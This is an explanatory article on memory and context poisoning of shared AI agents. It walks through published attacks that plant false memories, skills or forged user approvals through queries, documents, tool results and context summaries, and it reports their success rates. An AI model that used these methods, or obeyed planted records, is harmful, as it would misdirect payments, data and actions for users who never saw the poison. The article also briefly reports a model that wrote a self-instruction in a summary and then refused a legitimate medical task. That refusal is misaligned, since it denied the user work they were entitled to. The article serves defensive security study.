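# Memory and context poisoning in shared multi-tenant agent systems, and drift from declared goals

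## How agents that serve many users store and reuse context

Memory poisoning and context poisoning are attacks on the text that an AI agent reads before it acts. An agent here is a program that wraps a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. The program sends the model a request, and the model returns either an answer or a call to a tool, such as a database query or an email to send. If the model calls a tool, the program runs it, sends back the result, and repeats this until the model returns a final answer. Many organisations run one agent for a team or for many customers, and let it reuse what it stored during earlier jobs. An attacker who gets a false or hostile note into that store can affect people who never saw the note, and the agent may then do something other than what they asked.

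In security engineering, a tenant is a party whose data and tasks a shared service must keep separate from everyone else's. A tenant can be one person, a team or a company. Products are often designed to share information within a tenant, but sharing it between tenants is usually a fault.

### What the model reads, and what outlasts the session

The context window is the text a model reads when it produces its next step: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, tool results and any memories the program has fetched. The window has a maximum length, so the program must select what to include. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, points out that agents act on a bounded state rather than their raw history. Software assembles this state by cutting, summarising, reordering and rewriting the history, and can lose an instruction in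 the process.

When the session ends, the window goes with it unless the program has copied something elsewhere. A bigger window does not change this. As Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, note, extra length improves recall within a session, but nothing in the window automatically carries over to the next one. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, draw the line in the same place. An episodic agent takes a task, finishes it and resets. An always-on agent is one whose behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions. (The name misleads a little, since the agent need not run continuously. A support agent that picks up last month's case qualifies.)

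That earlier state comes in several forms, and products mix them freely:

- Conversation history is the complete sequence of queries and replies. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) classes it as session memory, with a lifetime of one session, although some shared agents keep the transcript across sessions.
- Summaries compress that history, usually with a model doing the compressing. They lose things. A summary can drop the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, and a summariser with every right to edit the record can still turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact.
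- Retrieved records are short entries in a database. The program searches them by keyword, by links in a graph or by similarity of meaning, and pastes the best matches into the window. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does the same with documents. In Salesforce's *Agentic Memory*, a record of a user's preference carries a confidence score between 0 and 1 that decays unless new evidence reinforces it, and a preference the system merely inferred can never score above 0.75.
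- Files are notes in ordinary directories, which the agent opens with the same tools it uses for any other file.
- Skills are procedures that the agent distils from earlier runs and loads again when a similar job comes up.

A fact and a skill may both be plain text on disk, but the model uses a fact as information to weigh and a skill as steps to follow. A skill may also combine several past runs, which makes it harder to trace a bad step to its source.

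### Write, read, act

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give a compact model of an agent with shared memory, and it is general enough to cover all the forms above. Let $S_t$ be the content of the shared state at step $t$. A user $u_t$ submits an input $x_t$. The agent returns an output $y_t$ and may also take actions $a_t$ in the outside world. A write operation $W$ then updates the state:

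$$S_{t+1} = W(S_t, u_t, x_t, y_t, a_t)$$

At some later step $t'$ a user $u_{t'}$, perhaps a different person, submits $x_{t'}$. A read operation $R$ selects the part of the state that this interaction will see, the view $z_{t'}$:

$$z_{t'} = R(S_{t'}, u_{t'}, x_{t'})$$

The agent function $f$, meaning the model together with the program around it, turns the request and the view into a new output and new actions:

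$$(y_{t'}, a_{t'}) = f(u_{t'}, x_{t'}, z_{t'})$$

Because $f$ receives $z_{t'}$ rather than all of $S_{t'}$, a hostile record has no effect unless $R$ selects it. The write equation has no separate symbol for tool results, but Yang and colleagues count them as part of the interaction's raw trace, so a web page that the agent read for a user can also end up in $S$.

Their opening illustration, changed here so that the reuse succeeds, shows the three steps. A hospital analyst asks the agent to count last year's patients and specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent queries the database and correctly answers 2. $W$ then stores a record of the exchange. In EHRAgent, the clinical-database agent that Yang and colleagues test, the record contains the question, the knowledge the agent used and the code that produced the answer. Some weeks later, a colleague who also reports on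 rolling 12-month periods types only "Count patients last year". $R$ finds the similar stored question and places the whole record in $z$ as a worked example. $f$ reuses its date filter, and the colleague gets the count she wanted without explaining what she means by "last year".

Shared memory is meant to allow this kind of reuse. But the record keeps the analyst's interpretation of a phrase without the circumstances that made it correct, so the same reuse can give a third colleague a wrong number even without an attacker.

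In a real product, $W$ involves deciding what to store as well as copying it. Salesforce engineers describe a pipeline that either adds each candidate memory, uses it to update an existing entry, deletes an entry or disregards the candidate. According to Lin and colleagues, candidates can come from explicit user instructions, automatic summaries of dialogue, observations of the environment and memories that other agents share. Only explicit instructions guarantee that a user knows a write is happening.

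Lin and colleagues also divide a memory's life more finely into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. Writing and storing fall under $W$, retrieval is $R$, and execution is $f$. Sharing occurs when the person at step $t'$ differs from the person at step $t$, or when another agent reads the memory. Rollback means replacing $S$ with an earlier or cleaned version, and it gets much less attention than the other phases. The 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded focus more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it.

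### Why operators share memory, and where the sharing happens

The most obvious reason to store and reuse context is to reduce cost. An agent that has already worked out how to query an awkward database can reuse the solution instead of repeating the reasoning.

The more ambitious reason is that an agent with memory can learn from many users' cases without anyone retraining the model, which is slow and expensive. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes an industry-wide shift from fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to memory, and warns that the risks of fine-tuning move with it from a controlled training pipeline into the running product. The warning seems right, because someone normally curates a training set, whereas a memory entry can take effect minutes after a stranger typed the text it came from.

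Shared memory also supports teamwork. When a support case passes between several members of staff, or a group of agents divides up a project, each needs to know what the others have done. Central storage can help with security too. Red Hat lists auditing, versioning and content attribution among the capabilities of memory that a provider manages, as opposed to memory that each agent keeps privately.

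It does happen at several layers of a system, though, and an operator can close one while leaving another open.

The application's memory store is the obvious layer where agents keep and reuse context. EHRAgent keeps a single memory bank for all users, so records from one user's session can appear in another's. Salesforce's design links each memory to one individual and serves it to any agent in the same data space that deals with that individual, so agents share memories, but only about the same person. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used stricter isolation in a test travel-booking bot. Each user had a separate memory scope, so a compromise would affect only the targeted user. In the notation above, the bot's $R$ uses $u_{t'}$ to exclude other users' records.

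Conversation history is another layer of shared context. Yang and colleagues also test MURMUR, a framework in which several users talk to one agent and the full interaction history stays visible across user sessions. Their tasks come from a Slack-style workspace. One user's remark enters the next user's context as part of the transcript, without any search for relevant records.

Sessions can also share data through tool accounts, which get less notice. If two sessions have separate memories but use the same mailbox or database login, each can read what the other writes there. Credentials can also pass between agents. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a developer assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks, during a handoff, to an agent that should have had few privileges. An attacker can then ask the weaker agent to delete a private code repository or make it public.

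The last storage layer is the file system. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* treats memory files, local configuration and hooks (scripts that the agent software runs automatically at set moments) as parts of the agent's trusted operating environment. A service that gives each tenant its own database but runs every tenant's agent in one working directory has isolated the database layer but not the file system.

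### Three attacks, told apart by what persists

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction, although the writer has no authority to give one. Sotiropoulos describes a case modelled on EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an organisation an email containing a hidden request. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker. The attack works even if the assistant keeps nothing after the session ends.

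Context poisoning means corrupting the contents of the current context window, whether or not the program stores them afterwards. The corrupting text does not have to be an instruction. A false exchange rate in a tool result is enough, because the model will calculate with it. The false rate disappears if the program discards the window at the end of the session.

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into $S$, where it can influence later sessions. $R$ may then place that content in the context windows of other users, including users the attacker doesn't know exist.

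A single attack can combine prompt injection, context poisoning and memory poisoning. A web page carries a hidden instruction (prompt injection), the instruction distorts the agent's current work (context poisoning), and the agent saves a note from that work for later use (memory poisoning). When $R$ fetches the note a month later, the note poisons a new context window. What remains after the first session closes determines which defences can still work. Ding and colleagues observe that the safety argument for an episodic agent covers only one episode, in which the agent behaves well if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. A poisoned memory defeats that argument because the later user is honest and her request is clean, so filtering her prompt does not remove the poison. Lin and colleagues add that the original exposure ends before the harmful action begins,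 so a detector that examines single turns cannot observe both.

### What the agent is supposed to be doing

One must know an agent's goal to say that poisoned context has turned the agent away from it. The declared goal is the one set out in the operator's instructions and the current user's request. Identifying it is fairly easy when the agent serves one user, but requires a rule of precedence when the agent serves many.

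Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat each user as a separate principal, that is, someone on whose behalf the agent acts and who has objectives of their own. They write the agent's choice of an action $a$ as a constrained optimisation:

$$\max_{a} \sum_{i} w_i\, U_i(a; C_i, p_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}}, \Pi)$$

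Here $U_i$ measures how well the action serves user $i$, who has private context $C_i$ and authority level $p_i$, and $w_i$ is a priority weight set outside the system. $C^{\text{share}}$ is the context that all authorised participants can see. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the actions that an explicit policy $\Pi$ permits. The policy imposes two hard constraints. When two requests conflict, the agent may not override the person with more authority to serve the person with less, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

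The precedence rule also applies to an operator, a tenant and a user. The operator's limits come first, then the tenant's rules, and the user's request decides whatever those rules leave open. For example, the operator of an expenses service might forbid payments to unverified accounts, a client company might require a manager's approval above €500, and an employee might request a €430 refund for a hotel. The declared goal is then to pay that employee €430, provided the account is verified. A stored note that redirects hotel refunds to a different account is not part of that goal, however confidently it is worded.

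A standing preference stored in memory can be part of the declared goal. If the client company's administrator saved the rule "report all amounts in euros", that rule is part of the goal because the administrator had the authority to set it. Storing a rule in memory adds nothing to that authority, so the agent needs to know who wrote an entry before it can tell whether the entry is part of the goal.

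The chat interfaces that Yang, Zhu and colleagues evaluated offered no distinct roles for several end users, so the researchers had to merge everyone's messages into a single user role with name labels in the text. They tested 26 models. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue, and the tested model must list which instructions it accepts and which it refuses. Leading models frequently failed to keep stable priorities when users' objectives conflicted. The model received all the requests in that test in one turn, each with its author named, and the problem is harder when a memory record has lost its author's name.

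### OWASP's entry ASI06

The standard security label for much of this is "Memory & Context Poisoning", entry ASI06 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP published in December 2025. OWASP is a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the Top 10, and the expert reviewers included representatives of the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute.

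Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines the entry in his slides as "When poisoned context or memory steers an agent's future behaviour." He counts both short-term context windows and long-term stores as targets. The stores include summaries, RAG entries, cached state and outputs that the agent saves for its next steps. An overview slide, marked as a release candidate and carrying the older title "Memory & Context Injection", also lists the attacker's aims as planting false knowledge, biasing the agent's logic or triggering hidden or risky behaviour across sessions or agents.

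ASI06 covers both context poisoning and memory poisoning, and emphasises their later effects. The list's launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), likewise describes memory poisoning as changing behaviour long after the first interaction, and cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini assistant. Redirecting an agent through hidden instructions has its own entry, ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack". Prompt injection itself is in a separate OWASP list for LLM applications, where it still ranked first in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

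ASI01 and ASI06 overlap because a hidden instruction can cause immediate harm and also remain in the agent's memory. OWASP's wording for ASI06 also implies that an adversary planted the content, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes such as a colleague's wrong patient count.

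## How poisoned content enters memory and is retrieved later

Before a hostile record can affect anyone, the write operation $W$ must store it and the read operation $R$ must later select it. Early research such as AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues, 2024) skipped the first step by placing hostile records directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base, and concentrated on getting the agent to retrieve them. Each record contained a trigger, a piece of text tuned so that any request containing it would retrieve the hostile records. The attacker must therefore be able to edit the store and also get the trigger into other people's requests, as *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out, and few outsiders can do either.

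Later attacks use channels that outsiders can actually use: their own queries, documents and web pages, tool results, and files that describe past work. The agent's summaries of its own context are another route, since they can include text from any of these channels. In each case, the attacker only supplies text that prompts the agent to do the storing itself.

### How a search selects records

An attacker who cannot control the later request has to anticipate how $R$ will choose. Usually it chooses by similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns each stored question $q_i$ into a vector $e(q_i)$, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program converts a new request $q$ in the same way and scores every stored question by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

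$$\text{sim}(q, q_i) = \frac{e(q) \cdot e(q_i)}{\lVert e(q) \rVert \, \lVert e(q_i) \rVert}$$

It then pastes the $k$ highest-scoring records into the context window as worked examples, and the model tends to follow their pattern. The number $k$ is small, and the agents that Dong and colleagues tested use 3, 4 or 5.

The retrieval score measures only how closely a record resembles the query, regardless of who wrote it, so a false record scores as well as a true one that answers the same question. Records are also ranked against each other, so a store that holds little on a subject will readily return a poisoned record about it.

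Some agents add a keyword search. The usual method, BM25, scores a record by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight.

### Ordinary queries

Dong and colleagues call their attack MINJA, for memory injection attack. The attacker has an ordinary user account and cannot edit the memory bank or tamper with other users' queries. The attack requires all users to share a memory bank. Dong and colleagues consider this design common, and EHRAgent, the clinical-database agent from the previous section, uses it. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over another user's account.

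Suppose the attacker wants the agent to answer every question about patient A with patient B's prescriptions. The ideal poisoned record would pair an ordinary question about A with reasoning that looks up B. But the agent writes the reasoning, and a question about A gives it no reason to look up B, a problem Dong and colleagues call a logic gap.

The attacker closes this gap with a bridging step, a general claim at the start of the reasoning that would justify the switch from A's data to B's if it were true. An example is the claim that the hospital now keeps A's data in B's file. Because the claim doesn't depend on the rest of the question, it can redirect a question about A's medication as easily as one about A's last visit, and the attacker doesn't need to guess what the victim will ask.

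The attacker adds a hint to an ordinary question so that the agent produces the bridging step itself. The hint is a short chain of statements that leads to the false claim. The agent accepts the hint, states the bridging step, and looks up B, and $W$ stores the exchange. That record contains the wrong reasoning, but its question still includes the hint, so the question looks less like the plain one a victim would type.

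The attacker removes the hint by progressive shortening. They first resend the question without the hint's last statement. $R$ now returns the attacker's earlier records as worked examples, so the agent repeats the bridging step even though the hint is weaker. The attacker keeps cutting one statement at a time, four or five times in the experiments, until the question is ordinary but the agent's reasoning is still wrong. The repetitions also leave more poisoned records in the store, so a later query is more likely to retrieve several at once.

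Dong and colleagues tested this on three agents and four data sets. EHRAgent answered questions about two collections of hospital records, and the attack swapped one patient for another in MIMIC-III and one medication for another in eICU. RAP shopped in Webshop, a simulated store with 1.18 million Amazon products, and the attack steered it from one item to another. The third agent, which the researchers built themselves, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The attack moved its answer four letters along the alphabet whenever a certain term came up.

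Each combination of agent, model and data set had nine victim-target pairs. For each pair, the attacker sent 15 questions (10 on MMLU), shuffled among 50 unrelated questions from other users (30 on MMLU). The agent then received 30 new victim questions (10 on MMLU). The injection success rate is the share of attack questions for which the agent generated the wrong reasoning. The attack success rate is the share of victim questions whose answers contained that reasoning.

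| Agent and model | Data set | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | 100.0% | 68.9% |

MINJA's average success rates are 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack, according to the version of the paper with "Query-Only Interaction" in its title. The paper has also circulated as *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*. Some accounts quote other figures for MINJA.

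Injection is the easier part, because the attacker writes the question and can make it resemble the records already planted. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent also store every run. RAP keeps only correct runs, which its user can easily judge, but that check offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

The attack success rate depends more on what else is in the store. When the researchers raised the number of benign queries from 25 to 100, success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. They suggest that questions about different patients in that data set are short and similar, so benign records crowd out the poisoned ones. On eICU and Webshop the rate stayed above 80%. All the memory banks started with four records or none, so the rates might differ in a busy service.

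An operator who monitors only general accuracy might not notice the poisoning. On questions without the victim term, average performance fell by less than 2 percentage points on the medical and shopping tasks and by 10 points on MMLU.

MINJA takes a series of queries, but the attack in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only a single message, made up of an anchor and a command. The anchor is a passage full of words and subtopics typical of a chosen subject, such as health, so that many later questions on that subject will retrieve the stored record. The command is a short string that steers the model to a fixed answer once the record is in the context window. An attacker cannot know what other memories will surround the string or how deep in the prompt it will sit, so Tian and colleagues optimised it over many artificial prompts and positions, using the model's gradients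 to choose each change.

On MemoryOS, a memory system with short-, mid- and long-term layers, up to 35.4% of queries on the subject retrieved the record and up to 76.6% of attacks succeeded. The second figure appears to count only queries that had retrieved the record. If so, at most about 27% of all queries on the subject produced the attacker's answer. The attack also needs gradients, which restricts its use because companies do not publish the internals of their proprietary models. A string optimised on one open model transferred to larger and fine-tuned models in the same family but mostly failed on other families.

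### Records of past work

Agents that learn from experience save records of jobs that went well and imitate them when a similar job comes up. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploited this by planting records of successful jobs that never happened. The attack targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent in the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o.

The attacker puts a note among a project's documentation, where the agent will read it. The note looks like ordinary advice and contains code. The agent runs the code, which builds a memory store in a shared location, and later sessions load that store. It holds 100 sound records about tasks such as cleaning data and writing reports, and 10 that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation check or sending data to an outside server. The unsafe records are tagged as validated and safe. The attacker words them like questions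 that analysts often ask, without adding a special trigger.

For each request, the agent retrieves the top 3 records by BM25 keyword score and the top 3 by embedding similarity, and uses every record that appears in either list. A poisoned record therefore needs to rank well in only one of the two searches. Suppose a user asks for a quick way to check the format of a table. The keyword search returns clean records A and B and a poisoned record P, which also promises something quick. The embedding search returns A, P and a second poisoned record Q, which describes the same task in different words. The model then receives A, B, P and Q as examples, half of them poisoned.

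The measured result was close to this. Srivastava and He wrote 12 test queries on ordinary analysis tasks. Each query could return up to six records, but the two searches returned some of the same ones, so the total was 48, an average of four per query. The 10 poisoned records made up 9% of the 110 in the store but accounted for 23 of the 48 retrievals (47.9%).

That figure describes retrieval alone. Srivastava and He argue that the agent then imitates the unsafe records, but they don't report how often it did. They also wrote the poisoned records, the sound records and the test queries themselves, and a store with thousands of real cases might return far fewer poisoned records. The attack also assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documentation, which would make it vulnerable even without a memory. Memory prolongs the attack because the poisoned records keep reaching new users after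 somebody has deleted the note.

### Documents and web pages

MINJA and MemoryGraft poison a store that many people use. Giving each user a private memory would stop MINJA's basic form, but outsiders' text could still reach the assistant through material that users ask it to read. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) studies this case. The attacker controls a document, web page or code repository and wants the assistant to store a false memory about the user who asked it to read the text. A marketing page might cause the assistant to record that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. A more dangerous false memory would be that the user wants exported files uploaded to a particular server. The attacker never sees the memory store and takes no part in the later conversation.

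The researchers built 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news, legal filings, patents and code. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a preference or belief of the user, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as which tool to use. To find wording that gets a memory stored, the researchers had one language model propose templates and another explain why some failed, until a single template worked with many documents and memories. As a baseline, they hid the false memory in a fake customer review. This worked less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it worked in most cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro when the memory was a preference and the model saved memories itself.

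Some assistants let the model save memories with a tool. Others use a memory manager, a separate program that reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. The table gives the share of attempts that stored the false memory. Its last column shows how often a stored action memory, once retrieved for a related task, changed what the agent did.

| Model | Preference stored, model saves | Action stored, model saves | Action stored, separate manager | Action memory used once retrieved |
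|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the action memories, but it acted on 60% of those that the researchers placed in its context. A model's resistance to storing such memories is therefore weak evidence that it will resist acting on them. How often a model stores false memories also depends on the setup it runs in. GPT-5.5 stored fewer of them when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with the document layout and memory tool of another provider's assistant than it did in its own setup.

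For the later stages the researchers mixed the false memories with harmless ones and opened new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests concerned the same subject as the false memory and half did not. A related request brought the memory back in 90% to 98% of cases. For unrelated requests the figure was 3% to 8% for preferences and 13% to 18% for actions. Even when a false preference did reach the window during an unrelated conversation, it affected at most 6% of them. (The range of 60% to 89% that people quote from this study is the last column of the table. The paper's introduction words it as a retrieval rate, which is a slip.)

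Multiplying rates from separate tests can mislead, so Pulipaka and colleagues also ran the stages together. With related requests, 41.0% to 73.9% of attacks on preferences succeeded, depending on the model. For attacks on actions, the range was 3.0% to 66.0%, and with unrelated requests no model exceeded 5%. They also repeated 25 attacks manually on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each assistant stored the memory in 24 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so this result shows that the attack carries over to real products but doesn't measure its general success rate.

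### Tool results, and how long planted content waits

The false memories in that study lay dormant in the store until a suitable request arrived. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined dormancy when the hostile text comes from a tool result. They compared three places where that text can remain dormant: the session context (the conversation history carried over to later requests), a memory the agent saves, and a skill (one of the reusable procedures described earlier) into which the agent incorporates the text.

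The tests ran in a simulated environment with 330 tools. Another language model made up the tools' outputs, so no real payment or deletion could occur. In the main experiment, the agent read the hostile text during one request, and a harmless-looking request that followed could trigger it. The researchers wrote 474 cases and ran each in four ways: once with a baseline attack meant to work immediately, and once for each of the three places. They ran the resulting 1,896 tests on seven models and used fixed rules to check whether the agent had carried out the harmful action with the attacker's values.

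The planted content also took three forms: an instruction to do something harmful when a certain kind of task came up, an instruction missing a detail that the agent had to get from the user, and false information, such as a wrong account number. The table shows mean attack success rates across the seven models.

| Planted content | Immediate attack | Session context | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
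| Instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction that needs a detail from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Malicious instructions work better when they take effect later rather than immediately, and they work best when stored as a skill, which the model reads as steps to follow. In one run with Qwen3.5-Plus, the agent had saved a malicious instruction inside a skill for finding locations. When a user asked for nearby coffee shops, the agent first asked her for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. She gave accurate answers, and the agent granted that person access to the repository before listing the coffee shops.

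With false facts, by contrast, the user herself asks for the harmful kind of action, and the stored fact only changes its target. In one test, the user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop, and the attacker had planted the wrong product ID. False facts succeeded most often in session context, probably because the transcript keeps them automatically. When the attack relied on a memory or a skill, the agent saved the false fact in 68.0% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 73.2% of those runs. Once saved, then, a false fact is about as dangerous as one in the transcript.

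Individual models differed widely from these averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a planted instruction in 9.3% of cases when the instruction was in the session context and in 92.6% when it was in a skill. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 0.0% and 34.6%. Both models would have seemed fairly safe in a test that checks whether a model immediately obeys a hostile instruction it is shown. Qwen3.5-Flash, which had the lowest overall rate of the seven models, still acted on 80.0% of false facts in session context.

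An attack that fails at first can still cause harm later. In tests that combined planted instructions with the memory store, the agents called the memory-writing tool in 84.1% of runs, but only 32.4% of runs ended in harm. For two of the models, Li and colleagues took cases where the instruction had been written but had done no harm, and tried another trigger in a new session without planting anything more. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the share of written instructions that had done harm rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. For instructions in skills, the share rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%.

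Delay weakens poisoned content more in some forms of storage than in others. When the researchers placed up to 20 other interactions between the planting and the trigger, the success rate of false facts in session context fell from 62.7% to 40.7%. In skills, it fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%. New text buries old text in a conversation, but an agent reopens a skill whenever a relevant task comes up.

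The researchers wrote this benchmark's trigger requests to activate the planted content. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, where half of the requests were unrelated, most memories stayed dormant. The two studies suggest that a planted record can survive for a long time but takes effect only when someone makes a request that triggers it. An attacker can make this more likely by wording false memories to resemble requests that users are likely to make, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. An instruction tied to something as common as sending an email will soon be triggered.

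Li and colleagues also tried 150 cases on each of two models in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working file, database and web tools in isolated workspaces. About 40% of the cases succeeded for each model.

Gao (2026) found in *MemPoison* that filters inspecting records as the agent writes them let in dormant records that look harmless alone but turn harmful when retrieved together or after a trigger.

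### Summaries of a full context

A long-running agent eventually fills its context window. The harness (the program around the model) then performs compaction, in which it asks a model to summarise the conversation, discards most of the original and continues from the summary. The summary can lose instructions, and it can also make text written by someone else appear to come from the user.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) traces one way poisoned content enters memory in coding agents. Before compaction, each message has a type that records whether it came from the user or from a tool. Some harnesses flatten the conversation into one string for the summariser and mark each speaker with a plain-text label, without checking whether the same label occurs inside a web page or file the agent has read. An attacker can therefore write a page containing a line that, after flattening, looks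 exactly like a message from the user. A summariser that works correctly will then record that line as something the user asked for.

Dabirsiaghi, of the security company Pixee, tested the summarising prompts and conversion code of nine harnesses. In the five that flatten messages (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands), the summary presented the forged approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of trials. This never happened in the four that keep messages typed (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue). Their summaries often kept the forged text too, but with a note that it came from a document.

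The agent did not always act on the false approval. In short test conversations, it ran the attacker's command nearly every time. With a full context window, which is when compaction normally occurs, the rate dropped to between 20% and 40%, although the false approval still entered the summary. Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete product, pi, in a container with a scripted user and a poisoned setup guide. The agent ran the command in about half of those sessions, and never when the guide lacked the forged line. There are no permission prompts in pi. The same false approval could do less damage in a harness that enforces a sandbox.

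Typed messages protect only the summariser's input. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the harness put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. Codex can therefore keep the user's words separate from a web page's while the summariser reads them, but still present the whole summary as if the user had written it.

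This matters for security tools that work out what an agent may do from the user's latest message. Fei and colleagues tested one such tool, Progent, on a case in which the user had named the account for her rent and a hostile notice mentioned a different account as plain information. When Progent read the summary, the rules it derived allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. When it read the user's own words, the rules never allowed that payment.

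The leading models that wrote these summaries usually flagged a planted instruction as suspicious. They seldom flagged planted data, and Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries could not fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system allows an action based on a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it allows one based on an attacker's imitation. If the system has nothing but text to go on, then

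$$p_L - p_A \le \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. An order to ignore the user has no innocent counterpart, so the distance is large and a model can learn to spot it. A forged bill in the usual format with a plausible account number may be indistinguishable from a real one. The distance is then 0, and a system that pays real bills will pay forged ones equally often.

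Repeated compaction does not correct such errors. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), deployed agents build each summary from the previous one, and every round can only discard more information. If one summary omits the fact that an account number came from a stranger's notice, the next summariser cannot recover it. The error outlasts the session if the agent copies part of the summary into a lasting file or someone resumes the saved session.

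An agent's summary can go wrong without any hostile text. According to Convective's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an unreleased model had occasionally written instructions to itself in its compaction summaries during training. OpenAI called this extremely rare and traced part of it to a bug in how summaries ended. Some of the instructions resembled crude jailbreaks, and the model ignored them when it resumed work. But it obeyed one that looked like an ordinary constraint, which limited it to 30 words and prohibited tool use. As a result, it answered a medical research task with a short refusal.

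## Contamination between users when nobody attacks

A record can be correct when the agent stores it and still cause an error later, because another user means something else by the same words. Yang and colleagues show this with the original version of the patient count described earlier. User A asks a hospital's agent to count patients "last year". The agent correctly takes this to mean the calendar year and answers 0. User B makes the same request but specifies the past 12 months, and the agent correctly answers 2. The agent stores this second exchange in shared memory. User C then types exactly what A typed. The agent retrieves B's exchange, reuses its date filter and answers 2, although C meant the calendar year and should have got 0.

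C is unlikely to notice, since 2 is a plausible number and the reply doesn't include B's definition. A filter for hostile content would find nothing either, because B asked a careful question and got a correct answer.

Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination. Information from one user's harmless session, valid only in its original context, influences what the agent does for another user and makes that user's result worse.

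### Running the same task twice

Agents make mistakes without any memory, so a count of wrong answers in a shared system would not show how many came from other users' records. Yang and colleagues therefore run each later task, the victim task, in two states of the memory. Let $S_t$ be the shared state before the source user $u_s$ arrives, and let $S_t^+ = W(S_t, u_s, x_s, y_s, a_s)$ be the state after the agent has stored that user's interaction. The victim $u_v$ submits the same request $x_v$ in both:

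$$(y_v^-, a_v^-) = f(u_v, x_v, R(S_t, u_v, x_v))$$

$$(y_v^+, a_v^+) = f(u_v, x_v, R(S_t^+, u_v, x_v))$$

The minus sign marks the clean run. The source interaction contaminated the victim's task if it caused the difference between the two results and that difference is harmful by the task's standards. In the example, C gets the answer 0 in the clean run and 2 in the other.

Yang and colleagues sort the effects into three types:

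- Semantic contamination changes what the agent takes a request to mean. One user wants the five most frequent lab tests and asks the agent to count microbiology cultures as lab tests, for a clinical dashboard. A later user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and gets a list that includes cultures.
- Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wants a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and the agent stores code that does this. The next user asks how many visits another patient made, and gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
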